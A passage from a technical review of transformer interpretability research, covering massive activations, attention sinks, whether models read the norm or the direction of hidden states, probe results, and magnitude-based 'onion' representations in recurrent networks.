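$$\sqrt{2622^2 + 1547^2} \approx 3044.$$

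Gupta and colleagues independently found a maximum norm of 3,288 in the same model, where the average was 44. So two of the 4,096 coordinates account for nearly all of the first token's length.

Which tokens have massive activations depends on the model. In Llama-2-13B and GPT-2, only the first token has them. In Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, delimiters and some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of", have them too.

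Massive activations hardly depend on the text. In Llama-2-7B, the largest one averaged 2,557 over 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model's predictions became far worse. When they instead replaced the activations with their averages, perplexity on WikiText stayed at 5.47, so the model uses these values as constants.

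Two years later, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how the values arise. One or two early MLP sublayers add them to the residual stream, where they persist because later sublayers add far smaller values to the same coordinates. Near the end of the network, one or a few sublayers add values of the opposite sign and cancel them. In the early sublayers, the output in an affected coordinate is approximately

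$$\lambda\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2 = \lambda\,d\,\cos^2\theta,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the rescaled hidden state that the sublayer reads, $s$ is a fixed trigger direction, $\theta$ is the angle between them and $\lambda$ is a large constant. With $d = 4096$, a token whose cosine with $s$ is 0.5 gets an output of $1024\lambda$. A token with a cosine of 0.02, which is typical of random directions, gets $1.6\lambda$. All the affected coordinates share nearly the same trigger direction, so they become large together and keep almost fixed ratios.

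The first token meets this condition because of its position. It can attend only to itself, so early attention sublayers apply the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns it towards $s$. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but the same tokens rarely did so in later positions. If every text begins with the same start marker, that marker's hidden state is identical in all of them, so its norm has a CV of zero across texts, although it causes most of the variation in norm among all prompt tokens.

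The same first token usually acts as an attention sink. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, 2025) removed the first MLP's output for only the start token in Llama-3-8B. The token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, instead of exceeding them about a hundredfold, and the attention sinks disappeared. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that sinks consistently appear in the layers after the jump in magnitude, and that the first token has nearly the same direction for all inputs in those layers.

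A model can learn attention sinks without extreme norms. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several variants of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch. Adding an RMSNorm after each sublayer cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while the proportion of attention sinks hardly changed (44.7% against 46.0%). Training without weight decay raised the largest activation to 12,275 and made the predictions slightly worse. The size of the extreme norms therefore depends heavily on training choices and is a poor guide to how well a model works.

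Extreme norms also occur in large models such as Llama-3-70B, Qwen2-72B and GPT-OSS-120B (Queipo-de-Llano et al.). Some newer designs reduce them. Gated attention, for example, multiplies the output of attention by values computed from the current hidden state. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that the largest entry in Pythia-410M was 17,536 with ordinary attention and 378 with gated attention.

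### Concentrated and heavy-tailed norms

Some papers describe norms as concentrated and others as heavy-tailed. Both can be true of the same layer, because norms can be concentrated among ordinary tokens but heavy-tailed across all tokens. Suppose the first token of a 100-token prompt has norm 1,000 and the other 99 have norm 10. The coefficient of variation is 495% with the first token and zero without it.

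The CV of all tokens also depends on prompt length. The same norms give a CV of 285% with 1,000 tokens instead of 100, and 31% with 100,000 tokens. Differences between models in the "all prompt tokens" column therefore partly reflect how many ordinary tokens accompany each extreme one. A tokenizer that splits the same texts into more tokens changes the CV even if the norms stay the same.

Gupta and colleagues measured norms for one million tokens of Wikipedia text in seven older models. The last two columns below are calculated from their means, standard deviations and maxima.

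| Model | Mean norm | CV | Longest hidden state / mean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 237 | 16% | 30 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 812 | 5% | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 78 | 17% | 18 |
| GPT-J 6B | 111 | 27% | 43 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 216 | 11% | 14 |
| Llama-2-7B | 44 | 44% | 74 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 26% | 45 |

The standard deviations were probably computed within each layer and then averaged, since pooling the layers of GPT-2 XL would give a CV well above 16% from the growth in norm across layers alone. The last column is rougher because it can compare a maximum from one layer with a mean over all layers.

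Llama-3-8B has a CV of 26% here, but the closely related Llama-3.1-8B has a CV of 126% in Aparin and Gaintseva's data. The most likely reason is that tokens with extreme norms were much rarer in the Wikipedia sample. The reported standard deviation for Llama-3-8B is 3.15, but it would be at least 5.4 if even one token in 10,000 had the model's maximum norm of 549.

A few extreme tokens can largely determine the first component's share of the variance. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that if the first token's squared norm is $c$ times the sum of the other tokens' squared norms, the share, computed without centring, is at least $c/(c+1)$. For a text of 512 tokens whose first token has 100 times the norm of each of the others, $c$ is about 20 and the share is at least 95%, whatever the directions of the other 511 tokens.

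### What chance alone predicts

Norms can be similar without any mechanism that equalises them. Suppose the hidden states form a centred Gaussian cloud with variances $\lambda_i$ along its principal components. The squared norm is

$$r^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i g_i^2,$$

where the $g_i$ are independent standard normal variables. Each $g_i^2$ has mean 1 and variance 2, so

$$\mathbb{E}[r^2] = \sum_i \lambda_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(r^2) = 2\sum_i \lambda_i^2, \qquad CV(r^2) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{PR}},$$

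where $PR$ is the participation ratio, roughly the number of directions that carry substantial variance. Taking the square root halves small relative differences, which gives

$$CV(r) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\,PR}}.$$

With 4,096 independent coordinates of equal variance, the coefficient of variation (CV) of the norm is only 1.1%, because thousands of contributions to the squared norm average out. A narrow range of norms is therefore partly a property of high-dimensional space. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, the CV of the last prompt token's norm is about seven times as large.

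The number of dimensions does not seem to determine how much norms vary in real models. The three instruction-tuned Llama models have 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 dimensions. In an isotropic cloud, the CV would fall with dimension, from 1.6% to 1.1% to 0.8%, but the measured CV rises from 6.0% to 8.0% to 8.8%.

For a Gaussian centered at zero, a CV of 8% corresponds to a participation ratio of about 78. Real hidden states have a shared offset, so this figure is not an estimate of the model's actual participation ratio. If the offset accounts for a share $C$ of the average squared norm and the states vary little along it, the CV shrinks to about $(1-C)/\sqrt{2\,PR}$. With $C = 0.6$, a CV of 8% would correspond to a participation ratio of 12.5. The spread could also come from different kinds of tokens having different typical norms, which a single Gaussian does not represent.

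The approximation fails when very few directions dominate, but the exact values are known for simple cases. A centred Gaussian cloud with equal variance in two dimensions has a CV of 52%, almost the same as Gemma's average for the last prompt token. A one-dimensional cloud has a CV of 76%, the highest any centred Gaussian cloud can reach. All the values for pooled prompt tokens exceed this limit, as does the base Llama model's value for generated tokens. Those sets must contain distinct groups of tokens or have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

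### Why Gemma differs

Aparin and Gaintseva attribute Gemma's large spread to its "post-norm architecture". Gemma 2 rescales each sublayer's output as well as its input, much like the variant with an extra RMSNorm that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained. Their result fits Gemma's CV for all prompt tokens, which is the lowest of the seven models. But they recorded only the largest activations, so their experiment doesn't show whether the extra rescaling makes ordinary norms vary more.

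It isn't obvious why Gemma's norms would vary. If all sublayer outputs have roughly the same length, the norm of their sum depends mainly on the angles between them. Ten vectors of length 1 add up to a norm of 10 if they point the same way and about 3.2 if they are all perpendicular. Gemma's norms could vary for this reason, but only if the angles differ a lot between prompts. The embedding layer is another possible cause. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute the unusually high starting norms in the earlier Gemma 7B to it. In that model, the first token starts with a large norm, while the norms of the other tokens shrink in the middle layers and grow again near the end.

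Architecture also can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma's CV for the last prompt token ranges from 17% on PubMedQA to 88% on scientific papers from arXiv. Gemma's second-lowest CV, 21%, is on CNN/DailyMail, the same collection on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's CV is highest. Separating the effects of architecture and text would require training the same model with and without the extra rescaling and comparing the norms on the same prompts.

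The comparison includes only one Gemma model, so the difference may not hold for the whole family. The tabulated values also come from a single depth, where first tokens in Llama and Qwen models typically still have their massive activations. Aparin and Gaintseva's plots for other layers show that the CV of the last prompt token is lowest after the final layer in all seven models. A method that reads the final hidden state therefore works with more uniform norms than one that intervenes at 75% depth.

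## Does the model read the norm, the direction or both?

In a pre-norm transformer, no single sublayer can detect a uniform change in the length of a hidden state, because the rescaling step divides it out. For any positive number $k$,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(kh) = g \odot \sqrt{d}\,\frac{kh}{\lVert kh \rVert} = g \odot \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h).$$

Normalization maps $h$ and $2h$ to the same vector, so an attention or MLP sublayer that reads this vector produces the same output for both. But the residual stream still contains $2h$, and the difference in norm matters once the sublayer adds its output to the stream.

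### Where the invariance fails

Implementations of RMSNorm add a small constant to the mean squared entry before taking the square root, which breaks the invariance to scale for very short vectors. For a hidden state of norm 50 in 4,096 dimensions, a constant of $10^{-5}$ changes the result by less than a thousandth of a percent. For a vector of norm 1 in 2,048 dimensions, roughly the length of an input embedding in Llama-3.2-1B, the same constant shrinks the result by about 1%.

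Uniformly rescaling $h$ also leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged, since doubling $h$ doubles both $h - \mu\mathbf{1}$ and $\sigma$. LayerNorm removes the component along the all-ones vector, so its output doesn't depend on the full direction of $h$, but Gupta and colleagues found that component to be small in real hidden states.

Post-norm designs, such as BERT, are an exception. They rescale after each addition, $h_\ell = N(h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell)$, and the next sublayer uses the result without rescaling it again. Doubling every hidden state at that point would double the queries and keys, apart from biases, and so quadruple the attention scores. Aparin and Gaintseva call Gemma 2 post-norm, but it also rescales the inputs of its sublayers, so uniform rescaling of the hidden states doesn't affect their outputs.

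The hidden states of real tokens also aren't just rescaled copies of one another. Suppose every hidden state at a layer contains the same vector of length 30 plus a perpendicular part that varies by token. If the perpendicular part has length 40, the norm is 50 and the shared vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the state. If it has length 72, the norm is 78 and the cosine falls to 0.38. A sublayer can then compute the norm from the direction, because the shared vector has the same length in every state.

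In *Size Doesn't Matter*, a paper on SAEs, Naihin and Stambler (2026) suggest something similar for models with LayerNorm. Scoring SAE features by cosine lost its advantage in the deep layers of three such models. Naihin and Stambler suspect that the mean of the residual stream carries information about the norm into the sublayers, but they didn't test this. A constant mean would also carry that information under RMSNorm, so it can't by itself explain why LayerNorm and RMSNorm models differ.

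### Long states turn slowly

The norm affects how far later sublayers can turn a hidden state. If a sublayer adds an output of length $c$ perpendicular to a state of norm $r$, the old state and the output form the two short sides of a right triangle, and the state turns by

$$\theta = \arctan(c/r).$$

Adding a perpendicular output of length 5 turns a state of norm 10 by 26.6 degrees, but a state of norm 100 by only 2.9 degrees. The difference persists over many layers. After twenty such outputs, all perpendicular to the original state and to one another, the state that started at norm 10 has turned by 66 degrees and the one that started at norm 100 by 13.

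*The Unseen Bias* (2025), a paper on models that process both images and text, gives the formula for an output at any angle $\phi$ to the state:

$$\tan\theta = \frac{c\sin\phi}{r + c\cos\phi}.$$

It concludes that image tokens, which have much larger norms than text tokens in these models, change direction more slowly. The argument depends on sublayer outputs being about equally long for all tokens. This might not hold in a trained model, which could produce longer outputs for longer states, provided that the states' directions indicate which ones are longer.

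Theoretical work on attention describes the same effect. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (2025) models hidden states as points moving over the unit sphere, with each normalization design dividing their speed by a different factor. The factor is 1 for post-norm and the token's norm for pre-norm. For designs that rescale both inputs and outputs, it is the token's norm times the length of the attention output before rescaling. Dividing by that length cancels its effect, so only the token's norm still affects how fast the token turns. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) also concludes that tokens with large norms change direction more slowly under pre-norm.

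The toy token "bank" shows how a hidden state's norm affects its later direction. Its hidden state after layer 1 was (3, 4), and the attention sublayer of layer 2 added (1, 5). The sum, (4, 9), lies 12.9 degrees from (3, 4). If the state had been (6, 8), the attention sublayer would have received the same input and added the same vector, but the sum, (7, 13), would lie only 8.6 degrees from the original direction. The MLP that follows would then receive a different direction. The norm at a given layer sets the weight of what the model has already written relative to what it adds later.

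When the first token has a massive activation, its hidden state has a very large norm, so an output added to it changes its direction very little. An output that turns an ordinary token's hidden state by 27 degrees turns one with a hundred times the norm by 0.3 degrees. This may help explain why the first token's hidden state keeps nearly the same direction through the middle layers.

### Rotating and rescaling the states of Pythia

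Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested the two properties by disturbing one at a time. They either rescaled a hidden state without turning it or rotated it in a random perpendicular direction without changing its norm. To make the two changes comparable, they moved the state by the same Euclidean distance $\delta$ each time. For a state of norm $r$, this requires a scaling factor $\alpha$ and a rotation angle $\theta$ of

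$$\alpha = 1 \pm \frac{\delta}{r}, \qquad \theta = \arccos\left(1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2r^2}\right).$$

With $r = 20$ and $\delta = 5$, the state either shrinks or grows by 25%, or turns by 14 degrees. They made these changes to every token in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model whose hidden states have norms of about 15 to 25 in those layers. They then measured the prediction loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences and the accuracy on 200 pairs such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", where the model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Without these changes, the loss was 4.107 and the accuracy was 89.5%.

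| Distance δ | Added loss, rescaling | Added loss, rotation | Accuracy, rescaling | Accuracy, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | not reported | not reported |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

At the smallest distance, rotation increased the loss 42.9 times as much as rescaling did. Rescaling did more harm to grammatical agreement, lowering accuracy by 20.4 percentage points at a distance of 5, compared with 1.6 for rotation. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and magnitude have partly separate roles, with direction steering attention and magnitude supporting fine grammatical judgments.

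The first half of this result fits the algebra. If the eight changes accumulated without the sublayers reacting to them, random rotations would displace a state of norm 20 by about 13 and random rescalings by about 11. The measured displacements at layer 15 were 35.9 and 12.7, so the sublayers amplified the rotations considerably and the rescalings hardly at all.

The ratio is 42.9 only for very small changes. It falls to 5.4 at a distance of 5 and to 1.4 at a distance of 20. Vardhan and Teja attribute the decline to a ceiling, because a model can't do worse than random guessing. But from a distance of 10 onwards, rotation pushed the total loss above 11, which is worse than the 10.8 that guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would give. Some states also had norms smaller than the largest distances. Shrinking a state of norm 15 by 20 reverses its direction, so "rescaling"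 it by that distance changes more than its norm.

The agreement result is harder to interpret. At a distance of 5, rotation raises perplexity from about 61 to about 2,600 yet barely affects the grammatical judgments. This can happen because the test only compares two nearly identical sentences, so a disturbance that lowers both probabilities equally doesn't change the result. The random choice between shrinking and growing the norm could add noise to the comparison if it differs between the two sentences. Giving both sentences the same disturbance would rule this out. Agreement is also only one grammatical phenomenon, so it seems too early to connect the norm with syntax in general.

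### What the repairs recover

To trace the damage, Vardhan and Teja saved values from a clean run and inserted them into a disturbed one. Inserting clean attention outputs removed 28.4% of the loss added by rotation and 15.2% of the loss added by rescaling. Inserting clean LayerNorm outputs removed 13.7% and 29.9%, respectively. They take this as evidence for two pathways, with direction acting through attention and magnitude through LayerNorm, but note that about 70% of each effect remains unexplained.

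The percentages are shares of very different totals. Restoring clean LayerNorm outputs removed 0.49 units of loss after rotation and only 0.20 after rescaling, although the 0.20 is a larger share of its total. The two repairs also overlap, so they can't isolate the two pathways. Attention and MLP sublayers both read LayerNorm outputs, so if all of those are clean in layers 8 to 15, all the attention outputs there should be clean too. Yet after rotation, this broader repair recovered less of the loss than repairing attention alone. Perhaps the MLPs partly correct the rotation when their inputs are disturbed, and cleaning those inputs removes the correction.

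Vardhan and Teja attribute the grammatical damage to the loss of a correlation between a token's norm and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Random rescaling reduced this correlation from 0.142 to 0.036, while rotation reduced it only to 0.126. But rescaling scrambles the norms by design and rotation preserves them, so some difference would appear whether or not the model uses norms to track grammar. Even the original correlation accounts for only 2% of the variation.

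### Other models

At a distance of 2, rotation did 56.8 times as much damage as rescaling in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 23.2 times in the smaller model. Vardhan and Teja suggest that larger models may depend more on direction. A simpler explanation is that the larger model has longer hidden states, so the same distance is a smaller relative change. Its ratios at distances of 5 and 10 were 24.4 and 6.0, close to the smaller model's 23.2 and 5.4 at distances of 2 and 5. Norms a little over twice as large would explain the whole difference, and Gupta and colleagues measured an average norm of 78 in Pythia-1.4B, which is more than large enough.

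OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, had a similar ratio of 32.7 at a distance of 2. But clean attention outputs recovered more of the damage from rescaling (34.4%) than from rotation (27.0%), the opposite of the result in Pythia. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation.

Vardhan and Teja think the type of normalisation probably explains the reversal in TinyLlama. This is doubtful because RMSNorm ignores uniform rescaling just as LayerNorm does, and TinyLlama differs from Pythia in many other ways. For example, if TinyLlama's states are much shorter, a distance of 2 could shrink some of them almost to zero or flip their direction. Measuring the norms, or defining the distance as a fraction of each state's norm, would test this.

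### Is an equal distance an equal change?

Matching the distances makes the comparison fairer, but the same distance can be a large change in one direction and a small one in another. If hidden states have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, a step of 5 is half a standard deviation along the first and five along the second. The same problem affects norms. A 25% change is about three standard deviations in a model whose norms have a CV of 8%, but only about half of one if the CV is 53%, as it is for Gemma's last prompt tokens.

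A random rotation mostly moves a state along axes on which real states hardly differ. That could make it unusually harmful, because the model wasn't trained on such states, or unusually harmless, because the model makes little use of those axes. One result from Aparin and Gaintseva supports the second possibility. They rotated hidden states already steered towards a concept, keeping the norm and the alignment with the concept fixed. At their largest angle, perplexity rose by 15% to 21% for random directions and by 32% to 43% for principal components. They tested only two directions of each kind, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that random rotations may understate how much direction matters.

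Vardhan and Teja propose matching the two changes by how sensitive the loss is to each axis. That would help with comparing axes, but once the changes are scaled by their effect on the loss, they can't show which kind affects it more. Scaling each change by how much real tokens vary would be better for that.

### Exchanging norms and directions between tokens

Naihin and Stambler swapped norms and directions between hidden states from real text. They took 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts at each of three layers of Qwen3-8B. The two states in a pair are $r_1u_1$ and $r_2u_2$, where $r$ is the norm and $u$ is the direction. They replaced the first state with either $r_1u_2$, to swap the direction, or $r_2u_1$, to swap the norm. They then used KL divergence to measure how far each swap shifted the model's probabilities for the next token.

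Swapping directions had 219 times the effect of swapping norms in the comparison the paper emphasises, and between 87 and 2,560 times across the three layers. Elsewhere the paper gives a ratio of only about 10 for layer 18, which doesn't fit that range. It concludes that direction dominates the model's computation.

A ratio of 87 or 219 doesn't by itself establish a special role for direction, because a new direction replaces nearly everything the state encodes, while a new norm may be a small change. Suppose norms average 100 with a CV of 8%, and two random states have a cosine of 0.5. Swapping the norm then moves a state by about 11, and swapping the direction moves it by 100. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so we would expect a ratio of about 80 even if the model were equally sensitive to both. This estimate is rough, because the change of direction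 is not small.

Their second test makes larger changes to the norm, multiplying it by a factor between 0.5 and 5, and compares this with replacing the token's direction with a random one. Randomizing the direction had 2.2 times the effect of rescaling the norm at layer 9, 3.5 times at layer 18 and 11.6 times at layer 27. At layer 9, then, rescaling had nearly half the effect of randomizing the direction, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model doesn't read magnitude.

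The increase with depth follows from the turning angle. A state's norm has its effect through later additions, and a state near the end of the network has fewer of them ahead. After the last layer, only the final RMSNorm remains, so changing the norm there would have practically no effect and the ratio would be almost infinite. Naihin and Stambler also mention the shrinking number of later layers. They also describe RMSNorm as progressively erasing magnitude, but the residual stream keeps its norm.

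Another of their measurements shows the same pattern across layers. They removed a hidden state's component along directions from a trained SAE and tested whether the component's size or the cosine between the direction and the state better predicted the effect on the output. Cosine was the better predictor for about 44% of directions at layer 9, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. Among tokens with similar norms, it was better for only 40% to 70% of directions, so much of its advantage came from comparing states with different norms.

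### Probes on raw states, unit vectors and norms

To test what information the norm and the direction each contain, Aparin and Gaintseva trained three linear probes for each of seven models and four datasets: one on the hidden state $h$, one on the unit vector $h/\lVert h\rVert$, and one on the norm $\lVert h\rVert$ alone. The datasets cover truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and toxicity (CivilComments). The table shows the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it.

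| Dataset | Llama, raw state | Llama, unit vector | Llama, norm only | Gemma, raw state | Gemma, unit vector | Gemma, norm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% | 57.6% | 58.4% | 51.7% |
| SST-2 | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% | 71.6% | 71.0% | 48.8% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 88.4% | 47.9% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 51.1% |
| CivilComments | 84.0% | 83.9% | 53.1% | 65.9% | 65.0% | 46.6% |

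In all 28 combinations, the raw and unit-vector probes scored within one percentage point of each other, and the norm-only probes scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance. For these concepts, dividing out the norm removes almost no information that a linear probe can use.

Gemma provides the most informative comparison. In the Llama and Qwen models, the norms of last prompt tokens vary by less than 10%, so normalising those states is almost the same as dividing them all by one constant and could hardly make a probe less accurate. Gemma's norms vary far more, yet its two probes still have similar accuracy. Both accuracies are low, however, so normalising had less room to reduce them.

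A linear probe on a single number can only set a threshold, so it would miss a concept that makes some states unusually long and others unusually short. Probes also show only what information is available, and a norm can affect the output without containing any information about sentiment. Aparin and Gaintseva themselves found that the norm of a steered state affects how fluent the model's text is.

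### Properties the tests leave out

Truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity are properties of whole passages, and there is little reason to expect them to change a vector's norm. Position is more likely to affect it. Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms depend strongly on position within the prompt, and in Llama and Qwen models a probe given only the norm could probably identify the first token almost perfectly. Token frequency may also affect the norm, because it correlates with the norms of input embeddings, but none of these tests covers frequency.

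Probes can read part of speech from the norm, but much less accurately than from the direction. Using six categories, for which chance is 16.7%, Vardhan and Teja got 29.7% accuracy from the norm alone, 81.6% from the direction and 82.3% from the full state. In their layer-by-layer results, however, the full state averaged 91.6% over seven layers and the direction only 79.9%. The norm may therefore help a probe more than the first figures suggest. The gap could also come from how the probes were trained, since a probe on unit vectors needs larger weights and is therefore more restricted by a penalty on large weights.

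*Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) compared several small models on TruthfulQA and found that a large norm does not necessarily accompany an uncertain prediction. But differences between models are weak evidence about differences between tokens. A proper test would check whether the norm predicts the certainty of the next-token prediction within one model and layer, with position held constant.

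The probe results are also not evidence against the importance of the magnitude of a feature's coefficient, because dividing a state by its norm leaves the ratios between its feature coefficients unchanged.

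## Can two features share a direction and differ only in magnitude?

Small recurrent networks can store several pieces of information along one direction and distinguish them only by magnitude. There is no comparably clear case in a transformer so far, although normalisation doesn't rule one out.

### Levels, bands and shells

Let $\varphi$ be a unit vector and $\alpha$ a hidden state's coefficient along it. In the simplest case, two features that share a direction are two positive values of $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha = 2$ means that a text is about rivers and $\alpha = 6$ means that it is about oceans. If the model only represents the amount of water, these are two intensities of one feature. They are separate features only if the model uses them for different things.

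A linear probe can separate two levels because it includes a bias. The score $\alpha - 4$ is negative for rivers and positive for oceans. Whether the two features share a direction depends on the choice of zero point, because they lie in opposite directions when measured from $4\varphi$.

A ray can also hold several bands, for example sport at 2, business at 4 and science at 6. No single threshold picks out business, but three neurons can do it with

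$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha - 3) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha - 4) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha - 5),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 at $\alpha = 4$ and 0 at 2 and 6. A probe that gives each class its own linear score and picks the highest also works here, with scores of 0 for sport, $\alpha - 3$ for business and $2\alpha - 8$ for science. It fails if one class occupies two bands with another class between them, because each linear score can be the highest only over one unbroken interval.

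Concentric shells use many directions, each at several lengths. For example, direction can represent the token, with $a$ = (1, 0) and $b$ = (0, 1), and length its position, with 1 for the first place and 0.4 for the second. Adding the scaled vectors stores the sequence, so "ab" becomes (1, 0.4) and "ba" becomes (0.4, 1). To read the sequence back, a network takes the direction with the largest coefficient, subtracts that token's scaled vector, and repeats. No direction belongs to a position, so a linear method that looks for a direction for the second position won't find one.

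### A network that stores order as scale

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found shells of this kind in gated recurrent units (GRUs). GRUs are an older type of network that reads one token at a time and updates a single hidden state. The networks read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 symbols and then had to repeat them in order. Everything a network stored about the sequence had to fit into the $N$ numbers of its hidden state.

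The researchers first tested whether each position had its own linear subspace. They learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. Then they replaced the coordinates of some positions with those from another sequence and checked whether the network repeated the correct mixture of the two. In a variant, they looked for subspaces that held pairs of neighbouring tokens.

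Their scale-based test used a learned vector $e$ for each symbol. To replace token $x$ with token $y$ at position $j$, they computed

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_y - e_x), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + b,$$

where $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned vectors that are the same for all symbols. The table shows how often each intervention produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Hidden size | Accuracy on the task | Linear, single tokens | Linear, token pairs | Scale-based |
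|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The small networks solved the task, but the search found no linear subspaces in them. Their gates, which control how much of each new token enters the hidden state, closed gradually and all together, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before. In the largest networks, the gates for different coordinates closed sharply at different times, so each position had its own coordinates. The small networks' hidden states were probably too small for a linear code, which needs 270 distinguishable directions for nine positions and 30 symbols (300 by the paper's count). A scale code needs only 30.

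The search probably didn't fail because the networks were small. As a control, Csordás and colleagues trained other GRUs that did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence, and in these the linear intervention on token pairs worked 95% of the time at size 64. The comparison also shows that the shells depend on this feedback, which lets a network subtract the token it has just produced and so expose the next one. From the states of the original networks of size 64, a linear probe recovered 1% of the sequences, an MLP probe recovered 4%, and a probe that removed one token at a time recovered 97%.

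They call these states onion representations and also built a toy version, in which each token enters at 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. All five training runs reached perfect accuracy. The factor has to be below one half so that later tokens together can't outweigh an earlier one. At 0.4, the later tokens add up to at most 0.67 times the scale of the current one. At 0.6, the sequence "abbb" would become (1, 1.18), and the network would wrongly output $b$ first.

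The scale-based intervention is less strict than the toy model, because $s_j$ has a separate value for every coordinate. Suppose $e$ = (1, 1), and one coordinate shrinks by a factor of 0.4 per position and the other by 0.8. The token's vector is then (0.4, 0.8) at position 1 and (0.064, 0.512) at position 3, so it has turned by about 20 degrees. This flexibility probably explains why the intervention succeeds 94% of the time at size 1,024, where each position has its own subspace. Its success is therefore not enough to establish a code based on magnitude. In the small networks, the synchronised gates and the failure of the linear interventions provide the rest of the evidence.

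### Is there a transformer case?

These GRUs contain no LayerNorm or RMSNorm, so the scale of the hidden state directly affects the gates and the output. A pre-norm transformer rescales each state before passing it to a sublayer, which would remove some of the information in an onion representation but not all of it. In the two-token example, "ab" and "ba" still have different directions after rescaling, but "a", "aa" and "aaa", which are (1, 0), (1.4, 0) and (1.56, 0), all become the same vector.

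A transformer might get around this the way the peeling probe does. The probe's classifier applies LayerNorm to the state and picks the dominant token, which the probe then subtracts from the unnormalised state. Transformer sublayers likewise read a normalised copy and write to an unnormalised stream. But a transformer can use attention to look up earlier tokens, so it has less need to pack a sequence into one vector. Csordás and colleagues suspect that onion representations can emerge in transformers, but they did not test any.

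In their survey, Lee and colleagues list the GRU as the only example of an onion or concentric representation. Most of the non-linear cases they list for transformers have other shapes, such as circles for days and months, spirals for numbers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and a spiral for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. On a circle or a spiral, different values generally have different directions.

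*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) also found that a spiral model fitted better than an onion. It examines how representations of phonemes, the sounds that make up words, change with their position in a sequence. Their norm was largest at the first position and then fell, as in an onion. But their direction also changed systematically, which measuring norms alone would have missed. If magnitude alone encoded position, the same phoneme would keep its direction, with a cosine similarity near 1 between any two positions.

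The closest claim about a transformer concerns the norm of the whole state. Vardhan and Teja propose extending the linear representation hypothesis for models with LayerNorm so that directions represent concepts and the norm represents a token's depth in the grammatical tree. Tokens at different depths would then lie on shells of different radii. They call this a working hypothesis, and the correlation they found between depth and norm is far too weak to infer one from the other.

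To show convincingly that two features in a transformer differ only in magnitude, researchers would need to intervene on the coefficient along their shared direction. They would change it, for example from 2 to 6, leave the rest of the state alone, and check whether the model's predictions reflect a different meaning or just a stronger version of the old one. A probe that separates the two levels can't distinguish between these possibilities.

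### Activation ranges of single coordinates

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) offer evidence for bands in language models. Their "neurons" are single coordinates of the hidden state, mostly in the second-to-last layer. They found that each coordinate's values for texts on one topic roughly followed a bell curve. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, values of coordinate 1525 near the middle of its science and technology range came from texts about computer chips. Values near the top came from texts that mixed technology with business, such as one about Wi-Fi subscription plans.

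To test whether these ranges matter, they assigned each concept the range

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\; \mu + 2.5\sigma],$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinate for texts about that concept. They then set a coordinate to zero only when its value fell in the target concept's range, and compared this with always setting it to zero. They did so for the 30% of coordinates with the largest average absolute values in Llama and the top 50% in BERT and GPT-2. The datasets are news articles in four categories (AG-News), encyclopedia entries in 14 categories (DBPedia-14) and short texts labelled by emotion. The middle columns give changes in classification accuracy in percentage points. The last column gives the share of pairwise comparisons in which the distributions for two concepts overlapped by more than half.

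| Model and dataset | Target, always zero | Target, range only | Other concepts, always zero | Other concepts, range only | Overlap above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
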